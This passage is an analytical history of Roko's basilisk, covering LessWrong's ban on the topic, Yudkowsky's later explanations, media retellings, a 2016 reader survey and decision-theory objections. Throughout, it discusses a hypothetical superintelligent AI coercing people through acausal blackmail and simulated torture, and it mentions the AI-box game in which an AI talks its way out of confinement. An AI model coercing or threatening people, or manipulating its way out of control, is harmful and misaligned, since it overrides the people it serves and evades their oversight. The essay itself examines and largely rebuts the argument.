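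A researcher close to SIAI who had been Roko's roommate in Oxford took part in that exchange. He said that Roko had based the post on garbled versions of work the researcher had done at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He thought Yudkowsky had meant well, and he agreed that learning the idea would probably do most people more harm than good. But he thought the deletion was clearly a mistake, because more people had now read and thought about the idea than if Yudkowsky had left the post alone. He offered to bet $500 against $50 that the forum would not ban another topic in the next 20 months, about as long as LessWrong had existed. Those odds make sense only if he put the chance of another ban below about 9%. Somebody pointed out that the bet would give the other side a reason to provoke one.

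Another frustrated user tried blackmail. RationalWiki reports that this person threatened to make a global catastrophe slightly more likely each time they saw the moderators censor a post, by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting a harmful regulation passed. Carrying out the threat would have hurt everyone, including the user. Members took it seriously because they judged even slight risks by multiplying their probability by the whole human future. Yudkowsky, who had just told everyone to ignore blackmail, did not give in.

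### The evidence of distress

Yudkowsky gave readers' distress as a reason for the ban, but there is little direct evidence of it. Roko mentioned only one sufferer, the unnamed person at SIAI. He described that person's nightmares in the post, so an earlier encounter with the idea must have caused them. According to RationalWiki, people at SIAI were already discussing something like the basilisk by July 2010. In the deletion notice, Yudkowsky wrote that "at least some readers" had suffered damage, but he did not say how many, what the damage was, or how he had learned of it.

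IFLScience reports that Roko came to regret posting about the basilisk. When he returned briefly a few months later, he wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas" or followed the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. He regretted having acquired the means to do himself so much potential harm through a moment's carelessness or stupidity, even if the probability of that harm was small. He added that it was not very small, but "More like 1/500 type numbers".

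He did not explain exactly what had a 1 in 500 chance of happening, but a chance that small can still frighten people who don't expect the thing to happen. At those odds, Alice would do better to pay if the punishment was worse than 5,000 units.

Other reports are vaguer. RationalWiki's editors say they wrote their article because distressed LessWrong readers had emailed them for help, but don't say how many. Gwern, a LessWrong member, wrote that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, and mocked outsiders who described its victims confidently without knowing any. Some critics took the ban as proof that many people had suffered. Another LessWrong member replied that the moderators might just have overestimated how many people needed protection.

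RationalWiki also reports a 2016 survey that asked LessWrong members and people who had moved on to related sites whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk". Of the 1,606 people who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 said no. About a fifth therefore reported some anxiety, but that could mean a moment's unease or months of dread, so the survey doesn't show how many people suffered badly. The respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

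### From "the Forbidden Post" to October 2015

For some months, members usually called Roko's article "the Forbidden Post". The word "basilisk" was already in use on the forum. Besides jimrandomh's comparison with "BLIT", somebody in the July open thread had written that they would want the forum to remove a real "Langford Basilisk", such as a joke that made people die laughing. The name "Roko's basilisk", which cousin_it first used in early 2011, caught on slowly, and according to RationalWiki it only started trending on Google in late 2012. The name permanently tied the idea to Roko, who had tried to get away from it. Yudkowsky later tried and failed to replace it with "the Babyfucker".

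Members who wanted to discuss the ban wrote about it so cryptically that others struggled to follow them. Moderators occasionally went through the site deleting discussions of the basilisk, leaving pages full of the words "comment deleted". RationalWiki's editors say most of these discussions had been full of arguments against the basilisk. Mitchell Porter, a member who thought the forum should have openly discussed whether the threat made sense, wrote that hiding the topic had turned it into a legend.

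About two and a half years after the deletion, Yudkowsky started a Reddit thread for uncensored discussion of LessWrong and finally argued about the basilisk there. By 2014 the ban had weakened on LessWrong too. When the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk that year, members discussed it openly in *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, a thread with more than 200 comments, but they still weren't sure what the rules were. V_V, one of Yudkowsky's persistent critics, wrote that people "can't (couldn't?)" learn about the argument from LessWrong.

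In the same thread, one commenter complained that they and a number of others had been thrown out of LessWrong's Facebook group without warning a few months earlier. Several of them had taken part in discussions of a critical article in Slate. Yudkowsky replied that he had heard the group was giving people a terrible impression, so he had removed everyone whose comments he thought stupid, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of those he removed. A member who had lost access thanked him for the explanation, then asked which comment was stupid and whether they could rejoin.

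Rob Bensinger announced the official end of the ban in October 2015, in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*. He wrote that it "isn't in effect anymore", but did not say when it had ended. Moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions. A new page on LessWrong's wiki explained the argument and its history, so members could for the first time direct people who asked about it to an explanation on the site.

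### What Yudkowsky said in 2014

The wiki page quoted at length from comments Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014. He said he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko, called him an idiot and deleted the post. He had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it had promptly posted it on the public internet. It was obvious to him that an AI built on CEV would never do this, and he had dismissed that part of the argument as a red herring and gone straight to the whole class of similar ideas. He said his further error was failing to explain this to everyone else.

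That class worried him because somebody might find a variant that escaped the obvious objections. He saw no benefit to anyone in learning about such ideas, so he thought it didn't matter how likely Roko was to be right. He compared publishing the post to stencilling the lethal pattern on walls, as happens in "BLIT". He also said that, as far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had not harmed anyone. He gave some technical reasons why it did not work but withheld others, in case they helped somebody repair the idea.

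Much of this fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2010. In the earlier comment, he never claimed that a CEV-based AI would torture people, and he expected a Friendly AI to protect them from blackmail. The deletion notice supports his claim that he would have removed the post whether or not the argument was sound. His regret also dated back to 2010. The researcher who had lived with Roko said then that Yudkowsky recognised the deletion as a mistake, though someone else in the exchange thought he only regretted failing to do it quietly.

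Yudkowsky's statements about the source of the danger are harder to reconcile. In 2014, he said he had feared that an unknown variant might be dangerous. In 2010, however, he had written that Roko's own act potentially gave superintelligences a greater motive for blackmail, and had spoken of a dangerous thought that somebody had already had. Both accounts could be true if Roko increased the risk by encouraging others to look for variants, but Yudkowsky did not say this at the time. His 2014 claim that the basilisk had harmed nobody also differs from his 2010 report of "actual psychological damage", though he may have meant only that no AI had blackmailed anyone.

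Critics challenged these points in the comments under Bensinger's post. V_V quoted the 2010 comment at length as evidence that Yudkowsky had been "genuinely scared" and had thought that somebody could develop Roko's argument into a correct one. Bensinger replied that one of the quoted sentences was Roko's, and that Yudkowsky had openly admitted to fearing a variant. Bensinger gave three reasons for the ban: Yudkowsky wanted to spare other people nightmares, he wanted to guard against a version that worked, and he was outraged at Roko. Bensinger thought the outrage had probably mattered more than the fear of a working version.

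Another critic replied that if Yudkowsky had just been angry with Roko, he would have yelled at Roko or banned him. Instead he banned the topic for everybody and kept the ban for years. This is the best objection to the 2014 account, because anger can explain an outburst, and perhaps a deletion, but not why moderators were still removing comments long after Roko had left.

The two sides were closer than they sounded, though. Bensinger said he would be very surprised if Yudkowsky had seen even a 5% chance that a realistic quick fix could make Roko's argument work on humans. The critic guessed that Yudkowsky saw about a 10% chance that some version was viable. Either estimate is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2014, since he wanted to keep even improbable hazards off the forum.

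Some commenters went further and suggested that Yudkowsky was lying. One argued that Roko's conclusion follows if a future AI is powerful enough to torture people, is utilitarian and reasons acausally. The commenter thought Yudkowsky accepted all of those premises in 2010 and so should have believed the conclusion. Another called it almost certain that he was lying about his past beliefs. But he had written in 2010 that people should ignore acausal blackmail, so he was already rejecting the step from those premises to Roko's conclusion. He could not prove that this step failed, but that does not mean he secretly believed it worked.

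### Was the ban a good way to handle a hazard?

Yudkowsky's case for deletion depends on discussion of the post having no benefit to weigh against the risk, but critics saw an obvious one. Roko was describing how a planned AI might go horribly wrong, and V_V argued that a forum devoted to AI safety was the best place to find out whether he was right. Other members could show why if he was wrong, and designers would have to abandon that kind of AI if he was right.

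Bensinger objected that if discussing the basilisk exposed people to torture, Roko should have raised it in private first, and if discussing it was harmless, the argument was bad and deserved little attention. V_V answered that no private channel reached everyone who might one day build such an AI, and that Roko had no reason to trust SIAI to deal with the problem alone. V_V added that somebody else might think of the argument anyway, so designers would do better to hear about it early. Bensinger also noted that Roko could have argued against a utilitarian AI without the blackmail, because a utilitarian can justify many other atrocities.

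Some commenters thought about AI as security engineers do, and defended the ban on more general grounds. They argued that programmers take precautions even when they can find no flaw in their code. One said that German nuclear power stations train even their office staff to avoid paper cuts, to encourage a habit of caution. A critic replied that careful programmers ask other people to test their code, and that secret code tends to have more holes. The commenter answered that a public discussion was more like running untested code on a critical system. Both concerns were reasonable, and Yudkowsky could have addressed them by asking a few decision theorists to test the argument in private, without exposing everyone else to it. If he did, the worried readers never heard what the theorists concluded.

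Whatever one thinks of the aim, the method worked badly, because censorship tends to draw attention to what the censor wants to hide. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand's attempt to suppress a photograph of her house. Nick Bostrom advises in his paper *Information Hazards*, "In many cases, the best response is no response". LessWrong could have followed that advice. Readers had voted Roko's post down and would probably have forgotten it if the most prominent person on the forum hadn't told them in capital letters that it was dangerous.

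Houshalter, a commenter on Bensinger's post, defended censorship by arguing that people hear only about its failures, so even if it worked 99% of the time, they would know only about the other 1%. Houshalter's examples came from Reddit, where moderators can remove a comment while leaving it visible to the person who wrote it. On a technology forum there, a program had deleted every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Another commenter mentioned a user who had apparently posted for three years without discovering that nobody could see the posts. LessWrong had quiet removals too, and in July 2010 one member said that the site had hundreds of deleted articles, though many of these may have been spam or pages that their authors withdrew.

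Houshalter was right that we cannot tell from famous failures how often censorship fails, but the successful examples were all carried out quietly. Yudkowsky insulted an established contributor in public, deleted a thread that people had already read and announced a ban. Bensinger took this as a sign that Yudkowsky had not been trying very hard to suppress the idea, and hoped Yudkowsky would have acted differently if he had thought the risk severe. A newcomer to the site speculated that Yudkowsky had wanted publicity all along, but Bensinger thought it more likely that he had been angry and in a hurry.

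The ban probably did the most harm to the frightened people it was meant to help. Moderators deleted reassuring arguments along with the alarming ones, and Yudkowsky withheld some of his own objections for safety, so worried readers had to trust that those objections existed. Another member later said that explaining acausal blackmail without explaining how to resist it was like teaching people to make sharp knives without teaching knife safety. While the ban was in force, members could not explain on LessWrong how to resist such blackmail. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, V_V wrote that Yudkowsky had no right to complain if people learned about the argument from RationalWiki instead.

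Members in the 2014 thread suggested cheerful ways to repair the damage, including selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. A private message to Roko in July 2010 asking him to take the post down might have prevented the damage. If he did agree that the idea was dangerous to spread, he might have removed the post himself.

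## How retellings changed the story, 2010 to 2016

While LessWrong's moderators were deleting discussions of the basilisk, outsiders had to piece the story together from the few texts that survived. RationalWiki's editors did most of this work, and a novelist, two news sites and a webcomic then brought the story to a much larger audience. In some retellings Roko's well-meaning AI became evil, and many people mistook his argument against building it for an appeal to help build it.

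### RationalWiki's article

RationalWiki's editors first mentioned the basilisk in an unsigned passage of their article about LessWrong. One editor then started a separate article, *Roko's basilisk*, because answering frightened readers' emails one by one "doesn't scale". The editor later said no such emails had arrived since.

The article still has a section for frightened readers. It gives reasons the threat is improbable, says that other people have had the same worry and calmed down, and suggests seeing a therapist, because therapists know how to treat fears that patients already know are unreasonable. Elsewhere the editors make fun of LessWrong and advise readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

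They were nevertheless more careful about Roko's argument than most of the journalists who followed. They explain that his AI is the Friendly one people get "if everything goes right", unlike murderous fictional computers such as HAL and SkyNet. They also mention, well down the page, that Roko was partly trying to point out a flaw in CEV.

The introduction was less accurate. In 2015 it presented the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, the 17th-century argument that people should live as believers because a possible heaven outweighs anything they give up on earth. The editors called it "an argument used" to suggest that people should adopt certain beliefs about the singularity, "or even donate money to them". By March 2021 they had changed this to say that the basilisk "resembles" Pascal's wager, because it "suggests" that people should weigh punishment against reward and perhaps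 give money as a result. The new wording no longer implied that anybody had used the argument to raise funds, but the introduction still did not mention that Roko opposed building the AI.

RationalWiki's account of the basilisk's aftermath also hints at a financial motive. It reports that in April 2014 MIRI asked LessWrong members to think up frightening scenarios of AI taking over the world, "for marketing purposes". The cited post asks for concrete ways in which an AI might take over, and RationalWiki gives no evidence that the request was connected to Roko's argument.

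### Charles Stross and the first wave of readers

A journalist from the New York site BetaBeat came across the basilisk in July 2012, when rationalists in the city were still reluctant to talk about it aloud. The science fiction writer Charles Stross brought it to a wider readership on 23 February 2013 with a blog post called "Roko's Basilisk wants YOU". He had evidently been discussing it on Twitter the day before. One follower replied that it was a grown-up version of The Game, which players lose by remembering that it exists, and said he had retweeted it so that all his friends would lose too.

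According to RationalWiki, Stross argued that people alive today would be only very indirectly responsible for the AI, because it would grow out of a seed AI, a modest program that rewrites itself into better versions until it becomes superintelligent. He compared punishing somebody for not having created the final version sooner to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having had children.

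This would be a good objection if the AI were assigning blame. But Roko's AI punishes people to influence what they do beforehand, and a donor who brings the seed AI forward by a day also brings forward everything that develops from it. Stross's premise is a bigger problem for the argument's reliance on prediction, because a donor who can barely predict what one program will do is even less able to predict what it will do after rewriting itself many times.

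Two days after Stross's post, the blogger behind Rough Beast published a definition of the basilisk that matches part of RationalWiki's article almost phrase for phrase. In this definition, the AI "may punish those who fail to help it" and would do so by deducing a simulation of the person from first principles. It contains nothing about an evil AI or anyone raising money. However, the blogger added the idea that pondering the beast helps bring it about. Roko had written only that people who thought about the punishment were more likely to suffer it.

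Other readers assumed the AI would want revenge. In a Penny Arcade forum thread titled *Roko's basilisk or why we're all going to robot hell*, one participant said the robot god was no different from Pascal's Christian God. Another thought Stross had reached much the same conclusion, and the discussion turned to why anyone would attribute a human emotion like retribution to something beyond human understanding. Someone then pointed out that the AI was supposed to be a benevolent overlord and that anger had nothing to do with it.

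On 15 June 2014, a month before Slate covered the subject, a thread on the community site MetaFilter titled *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* reproduced RationalWiki's account of the distress. It opened with a report that some LessWrong members took the idea seriously enough to look for ways to erase evidence of themselves, so that no AI could reconstruct them. It also stated that Yudkowsky did not think the basilisk would work. The poster still called the AI Friendly, joking that readers might now be in danger from "a Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

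### Slate's evil god

The technology columnist David Auerbach published *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time* in Slate on 17 July 2014. He began by warning that reading on might commit people to an eternity of torment, and finished by begging "Almighty Eliezer" not to torture him. Much of this was obviously a joke, but he mixed the jokes with factual claims, and the two are not always easy to tell apart.

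Auerbach called the basilisk "an evil, godlike form of artificial intelligence". In his account, Roko had asked what would happen if "a somewhat malevolent AI" punished people who did not do its bidding, which left LessWrong's readers to choose between helping it and suffering. But Roko had described an attempt at a benevolent AI, and his argument was horrifying because good intentions might still lead that AI to hurt its supporters. If the AI is simply evil, its cruelty is unsurprising and the argument no longer applies to CEV.

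Auerbach also wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given "several LessWrong users" nightmares and brought them "to the point of breakdown". But the report of nightmares came from Roko, and it concerned only one person, who had them before Roko posted. In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky wrote of psychological damage to "at least some readers". Auerbach seems to have combined the two accounts and exaggerated them.

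Auerbach's main evidence for Yudkowsky's attitude was the angry comment of July 2010. He quoted the insults and the capital letters but left out the passage in which Yudkowsky told people to ignore all acausal blackmail, which RationalWiki quotes. Without it, Slate's readers had no reason to suspect that Yudkowsky thought there was a sound way to resist. Auerbach also wrote that Roko blamed LessWrong for leading him to the idea. But in the message Auerbach quoted, Roko expressed regret about transhumanism in general and his own carelessness.

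The editor who had started RationalWiki's article complained that Auerbach's Slate article neither mentioned nor linked to it. Auerbach may still have used it, since RationalWiki's editors had kept both the deleted comment and Roko's expression of regret, but the quotations the two articles share don't prove that he did.

Auerbach adapted Newcomb's problem to explain why anyone would give in. His basilisk offers two boxes. People who take both devote their lives to creating it, while those who take only the second risk eternal torment. He also suggested that the reader might already be inside a simulation run by the basilisk, an idea that Stuart Armstrong had raised in February 2010 and Roko had not used. This gives the reader a more immediate reason for fear, but it makes the argument depend on an AI that already exists, while Roko's AI needed people's help to come into existence.

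Auerbach also explained timeless decision theory with a variant of Newcomb's problem adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. In this variant, the alien opens the opaque box and shows the player that it is empty. Auerbach said the player should still take only that box, because the player might be the simulated one, whose choice determines what the real player gets. This is arguably closer to updateless decision theory (UDT), since a UDT agent sticks to the plan that looked best before it saw the contents of any box.

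Some of the article was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky banned the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the basilisk would exist. He also explained that the threat could only affect people who accepted all its premises and were willing to make the deal. But he then claimed, without naming any, that "at least some" LessWrong members believed all of the premises. Near the beginning, he wrote that "some very influential and wealthy scientists and techies believe it". He named two rich supporters of MIRI, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, and described them as enthusiasts for life extension or the singularity, but he gave no evidence that either believed in the basilisk.

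*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* lists Auerbach's Slate article in its bibliography with a subtitle about why techno-futurists were "So Freaked Out". Auerbach also repeated a friend's remark that belief in the basilisk might be "a referendum on autism". Both rest on the assumption that a substantial number of people believed in it, which Auerbach needed to show.

Yudkowsky had once compared the basilisk to the Necronomicon, H. P. Lovecraft's imaginary book of demonic spells, and Auerbach used the comparison to suggest forbidden knowledge. Three days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky gave the comparison a different meaning in a comment on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, preserved on RationalWiki. He wrote that even if the idea were broadly correct, a person would need fairly detailed knowledge of the hypothetical AI before it could do any harm, a condition he had also set in 2010,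 in capital letters. He added that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough.

Some members of LessWrong wondered whether the bad publicity might help them. In *Another LessWrongers are crazy article*, a thread about the coverage, a member who had always thought the deletion was a mistake began to reconsider. The member said the deletion had clearly failed if it was meant to protect people from nightmares, but guessed that nobody in the thread was having any. The member also thought skeptical visitors might come expecting lunatics and be pleasantly surprised, but admitted to being "probably the last person to ask about publicity strategy".

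### Business Insider and xkcd

In August 2014 Business Insider published a shorter version of the story. Its AI was "seemingly evil" but acted in the world's best interests, and on this point the article was closer to Roko's post than Slate's was. However, it said the AI would be "hardwired" to hurt people who had not helped it. Designers could avoid that danger by leaving the cruelty out. Roko worried that an AI that pursued humanity's wishes and reasoned acausally might arrive at the threat without anyone building it in.

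Roko had sided with the mob that wanted to stop the AI's builders, but the article ended with the opposite moral, that readers had better help the robots improve the world or the robots would kill them. It added that readers could no longer plead ignorance. The site Outer Places likewise reported that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an omnipotent AI. Neither article gave readers a reason to think of him as a critic of the project.

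In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd introduced more people to the name. The comic was about the AI-box experiment, a game in which one player pretends to be an AI locked in a computer and tries to talk the other player into releasing it. It mentioned the basilisk only in the hover text, which appears when a reader rests the cursor on the picture. Readers had to search for the meaning, and a LessWrong member observed in *Todays xkcd* that RationalWiki's page was "pretty solidly on top of google search". The member suggested that LessWrong publish a page saying what its members thought of the idea, but no such page appeared for almost another year.

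Yudkowsky strengthened the association with RationalWiki when he responded to the comic on LessWrong with about twelve paragraphs attacking the wiki, which nobody in the discussion had mentioned. Another member, Alexander Wales, told him that this was obviously poor damage control, even without hindsight. Yudkowsky also joked that future superintelligences must be punishing everyone who mentions the basilisk by making them read forum threads about it forever.

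### Rob Bensinger's corrections

Bensinger wrote his October 2015 post both to announce the end of the ban and to correct the story. He argued that most LessWrong users had never accepted Roko's argument. Anyone with a few points of "karma", a score based on readers' votes on a member's writing, could post on the forum, so the appearance of Roko's article did not mean that anyone else endorsed it. Bensinger complained that Auerbach had not addressed how many users, if any, believed in the basilisk, even though his diagnosis of them depended on the answer.

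Bensinger also denied that the argument was an attempt to raise money. He noted that RationalWiki's passive phrase "an argument used" left out who had supposedly used it, and that nobody ever cited an example. He thought that journalists had copied the claim from RationalWiki and that each new article then made it look better established, a process he called "citogenesis". He presented this as his reconstruction, and it is plausible, but Slate and Business Insider could also have made the same mistake independently, because a story about an AI that punishes people for not helping it sounds like a reason to help, especially to somebody who already knows about Pascal's wager.

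RationalWiki's editors later added a quotation from Auerbach's Slate article, in which he says he worries less about the basilisk than about people who think they have "transcended conventional morality". They use it to support a criticism of utilitarian reasoning, not a claim about what happened in 2010.

Bensinger identified a logical error in the retellings. Roko asserted that if people build an AI based on CEV that reasons acausally, it will punish donors who held something back. A person can say this without believing that anyone will build such an AI or that donors will be punished, just as a doctor can warn a patient that taking two medicines together would be fatal without expecting the patient to die. The journalists read Roko as saying that people would build this AI and that it would therefore punish those donors, so the sensible response was to pay.

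People who accept the conditional can also use it to argue against *P*, as Bensinger pointed out. In the textbook version of this inference, a person knows that *Q* is false and concludes that *P* is false too. Roko didn't know that *Q* was false, but he thought *Q* would be terrible and concluded that people should prevent *P* by choosing another design. The doctor reasons the same way when telling the patient not to mix the medicines.

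The confusion was partly understandable, because Roko had also offered donors the lottery ticket as a way out, as if they might really have to face the AI. But even with the ticket he was looking for ways to pay less, and in the comments he proposed changing the AI as the remedy.

Bensinger thought the distinction between the two versions mattered because extorting money with a bad philosophical argument is much worse than running a blog where somebody once posted one. He also criticised the mocking tone of Slate and RationalWiki, which could leave readers thinking that only forum hobbyists cared about Newcomb's problem, when philosophers still disagree about how to solve it.

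He accepted that LessWrong was largely to blame for the myths. While the ban lasted, members had little chance to explain themselves, and outsiders had to work from rumours and incomplete forum logs that they only partly understood. RationalWiki's editors could reasonably say that they had preserved the evidence and offered help when LessWrong would do neither.

RationalWiki's editors also defend their account by pointing to what members believed. They concede that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky ever advocated the basilisk, but say both "do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". This is mostly fair. Many members did expect a superintelligent AI, judge actions by counting the lives saved or lost, regard copies of themselves as themselves and take acausal trade seriously. One of them, Michael Anissimov, wrote in December 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk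 seriously. He had been MIRI's advocacy director but had left by then.

But "almost all" is compatible with members rejecting a premise that the conclusion needs. The editors' list of what the argument requires includes being able to model a superintelligence in one's head, which they note Yudkowsky too thought infeasible. He also denied that a rational agent should give in. Someone can hold every other belief on the list and still consistently reject the basilisk.

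A commenter, anon85, made a better case against Bensinger. Anon85 agreed that essentially nobody accepted Roko's argument exactly as written, but said that many members had found something like it plausible. Anon85 also argued that if Yudkowsky had thought such hazards impossible, he could have said so and left the post alone. Bensinger replied that people often used the basilisk as a stand-in for broader complaints, such as that LessWrong panicked over obscure ideas in decision theory. He said that critics who thought members worried too much about AI should still not assume that those members were terrified of acausal blackmail.

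Some retellings said that LessWrong believed the argument, while some defenders later said that the site had confidently dismissed it. Both accounts were partly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not believe the argument, but he treated it as dangerous enough to ban.

### The claims and the 2010 record

Five claims recur in these accounts or in arguments about them. RationalWiki's editors revised their article many times, so the second column gives the earliest account above that contains each claim.

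| Claim | Earliest account | What the record supports | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users believed the argument | The MetaFilter post of June 2014, using RationalWiki's wording, has "some" taking it seriously; Auerbach has some believing every premise | A few people worried, but other commenters' main response was to object, and the post had a score of −8 | Partly supported |
| The argument was meant to raise money | Auerbach has readers choosing between helping and suffering; RationalWiki's introduction, as quoted in 2015, adds donations | Roko wanted to replace CEV and said he was on the side of the mob | False |
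| The AI was evil | Auerbach, July 2014 | Roko described an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes, though he called the punishment unjust | False |
| Many readers broke down | Auerbach, July 2014, who has "several" | Roko reported one person's nightmares, and Yudkowsky reported damage to "at least some readers" | Partly supported: there was some distress, but no evidence of many breakdowns |
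| Yudkowsky banned the topic because he thought the argument true | Critics under Bensinger's post, October 2015; Auerbach had said only that he thought the idea dangerous | Yudkowsky told people to ignore blackmail, but he could not prove that this was right and feared that some version might work | False as stated |

The claim about the ban has lasted partly because Yudkowsky's phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought" is easy to quote. Wikipedia's article still included it in March 2026.

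### What a survey of readers found

For years people argued without any figures about how many members believed in the basilisk. In a LessWrong discussion of the Slate article, one commenter guessed that perhaps fewer than ten of those who knew the argument believed it, and that a larger number avoided the subject just in case, because of Yudkowsky's reaction. The commenter thought LessWrong was "unusually accommodating of people who worry about the basilisk" rather than worried itself. Another member had urged the organiser of an earlier survey to ask about the ban, so the forum could show that most people disagreed with the ban.

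The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, the source of the anxiety figures that RationalWiki reports, included a section on the basilisk. Of the 3,083 people who took part, 2,077 answered the section's first question. Of those, 1,521 (73.2%) knew what the basilisk was and another 158 (7.6%) had heard of it.

The organisers also asked where people had read the argument. About 20% chose Roko's post on LessWrong, almost as many chose RationalWiki, 14.6% chose LessWrong's own wiki, and 13.9% chose word of mouth. Only 3.8% had found it through xkcd and 4.4% had read it in a news article, so Slate and Business Insider did little to introduce this group to the basilisk. RationalWiki's true share may be higher, because Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within hours and some of the people who chose the post had probably read RationalWiki's copy.

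Asked whether Roko's argument was correct, the respondents answered as follows.

| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The 5.1% surprised the organiser, who had expected at most a couple of percent. Some of it may be noise, since about 4% or 5% of people will agree with almost anything in a poll, including that lizard people run the world. Eight of the 75 had also said they did not know what the argument was. But the organiser acknowledged that the real number might be higher, because believers could have skipped the question or pretended never to have heard of the basilisk.

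The wording is a bigger problem, because people could answer "yes" while endorsing opposite conclusions. One might think Roko had found a flaw in CEV, while another might have learned from RationalWiki that the argument was a reason to donate. The answers of the 339 people in the second group are also hard to interpret. They may have meant that the reasoning was valid but started from false premises, in which case they did not believe in the threat either. If so, the results include at most a small minority of believers to support Auerbach.

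Only about half of the 75 who believed the argument thought that arguments like the basilisk were dangerous because of decision theory. Among everyone who answered the question about danger, 53.4% saw none. The most common worry, chosen by 16.7%, was that such arguments "make everybody involved look foolish". About 13% thought there was some danger from decision theory, either alone or together with a social danger such as a cult using the idea.

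About a fifth of respondents reported anxiety, which seems to have been mostly brief. When asked for the longest time they had spent worrying, 714 of 1,518 respondents said they had never worried, 711 said an hour or less, and 93 said longer. Of those 93, 25 chose a week or more, including four who chose "years".

The organiser wrote that 93.8% of the people who worried had done so for no more than an hour. That figure is roughly right for all respondents, including those who had never worried. Among the 804 who had worried, the share is 88%, so worry lasting more than an hour was about twice as common as the organiser's figure implies, though still rare. When the organisers asked whether people were worrying at that moment, 29 (1.8%) said yes and another 60 (3.7%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything.

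Respondents also understood "worry" loosely. Only 331 reported ever having felt anxiety, but 804 said how long they had worried, and most of those chose a minute or a few seconds. They may have been counting the time they spent thinking through the argument.

The survey also tested Auerbach's joke in Slate about autism. Autistic respondents were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but the difference was much larger for people with anxiety disorders and especially for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These results fit RationalWiki's advice to see a therapist better than they fit the joke.

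All these figures come from volunteers, and only 13.4% of those who answered a question about LessWrong said they read it regularly. Badly frightened people may have left the community long before 2016, or avoided a survey that kept repeating the word "basilisk". The results also describe opinion six years after Roko's post, when many more counterarguments were available, so they can't show how many of its first readers took it seriously. Few outsiders seem to have noticed the survey results. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), by a critic of the rationalist movement, describes the basilisk as a meme for mocking LessWrong and says it is unclear how seriously anyone had taken it.

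The organiser also looked for evidence that MIRI profited from the basilisk. Respondents who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI, and so were those who had ever worried about it. Donors may already have been more interested in AI risk, which would also have made them more likely to know the argument and worry about it. The believers had given $6,601, about 5% of the total and roughly in proportion to their 5% share of the sample, though a single false answer could have changed the sums considerably. Among people who had worried about the basilisk, the most common donation was $10, whereas the AI in Roko's argument would have wanted all their disposable income.

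## Does the threat give the AI a reason to act?

Most of the people who judged Roko's argument in the 2016 survey thought it was wrong. Between 2010 and 2015, members of LessWrong and outside critics had objected that punishing people after the fact achieves nothing, that nobody can tell whether the AI would do it, that people can simply refuse, and that an AI with human values would not torture anyone. Many also thought the argument shared the faults of Pascal's wager. Some of these objections are much better than others, and the one Roko's first readers relied on most is weak on its own.

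### Punishing people after the fact

Roko's first readers objected that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people for past decisions about whether to donate. In a 2014 comment quoted on the LessWrong wiki, Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk. This objection is decisive for an AI that follows CDT, as it was for Bob.

TomR, who commented on the wiki's page in 2019, suggested that the AI might punish people to establish its credibility. Shopkeepers similarly prosecute a thief who has already eaten the goods, to deter the next one. But a singleton has no rivals to impress and can stop troublemakers directly. Even if it wanted to be feared, it would be threatening people alive at that time, who could see what it was doing, and it could make an example of them more easily than of donors from 2010.

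DanArmak, a commenter in *Todays xkcd*, described another way an AI might come to punish people. People might build an AI that punishes everyone who didn't help build it, because they feared that somebody else would build one first. That AI would punish people because it was designed to, whether or not it gained anything, and even a follower of CDT would have reason to fear it. However, somebody would have to start the race, and DanArmak saw no strong reason to expect that. Roko's argument was also supposed to apply to an AI whose designers meant well.

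Yudkowsky did not think the objection from causal decision theory was enough. He pointed out that many theorists deny that two rational players must defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Most of their reasons also count against the claim that the AI has nothing to gain. Someone who cooperates with an exact copy of themselves gives up a few dollars without causing the copy to do anything. Anyone who thinks this is rational already accepts that an agent can have good reason to give something up for a benefit that doing so does not cause, and the AI could have the same kind of reason to punish.

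The wiki's editors add that a decision theory that allows an agent to carry out a threat that leaves it worse off does not have to recommend that the target give in. Cooperation with a copy shows that the AI could have a reason to punish people, but whether it has one depends on how they would respond.

### What punishment would have to achieve

The resources needed for punishment may matter little, as a simple calculation shows. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from any of these writers. Suppose the AI gains *G* units whenever a person helps it and uses *k* units to punish each person who refuses. Let *u* be the share of people who refuse even though the AI really would punish them. The remaining 1 − *u* help.

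The AI could also be a bluffer, which people may fear but which would never carry out the threat. Let *d* be the amount by which being a punisher rather than a bluffer raises the chance that a person helps. For each person who knows about the threat, the AI can then expect the following:

| Kind of AI | Share who help | Expected gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 1 − *u* | (1 − *u*)*G* − *uk* |
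| Bluffer | 1 − *u* − *d* | (1 − *u* − *d*)*G* |

Subtracting the second gain from the first leaves *dG* − *uk*, so punishing pays only if *dG* is greater than *uk*.

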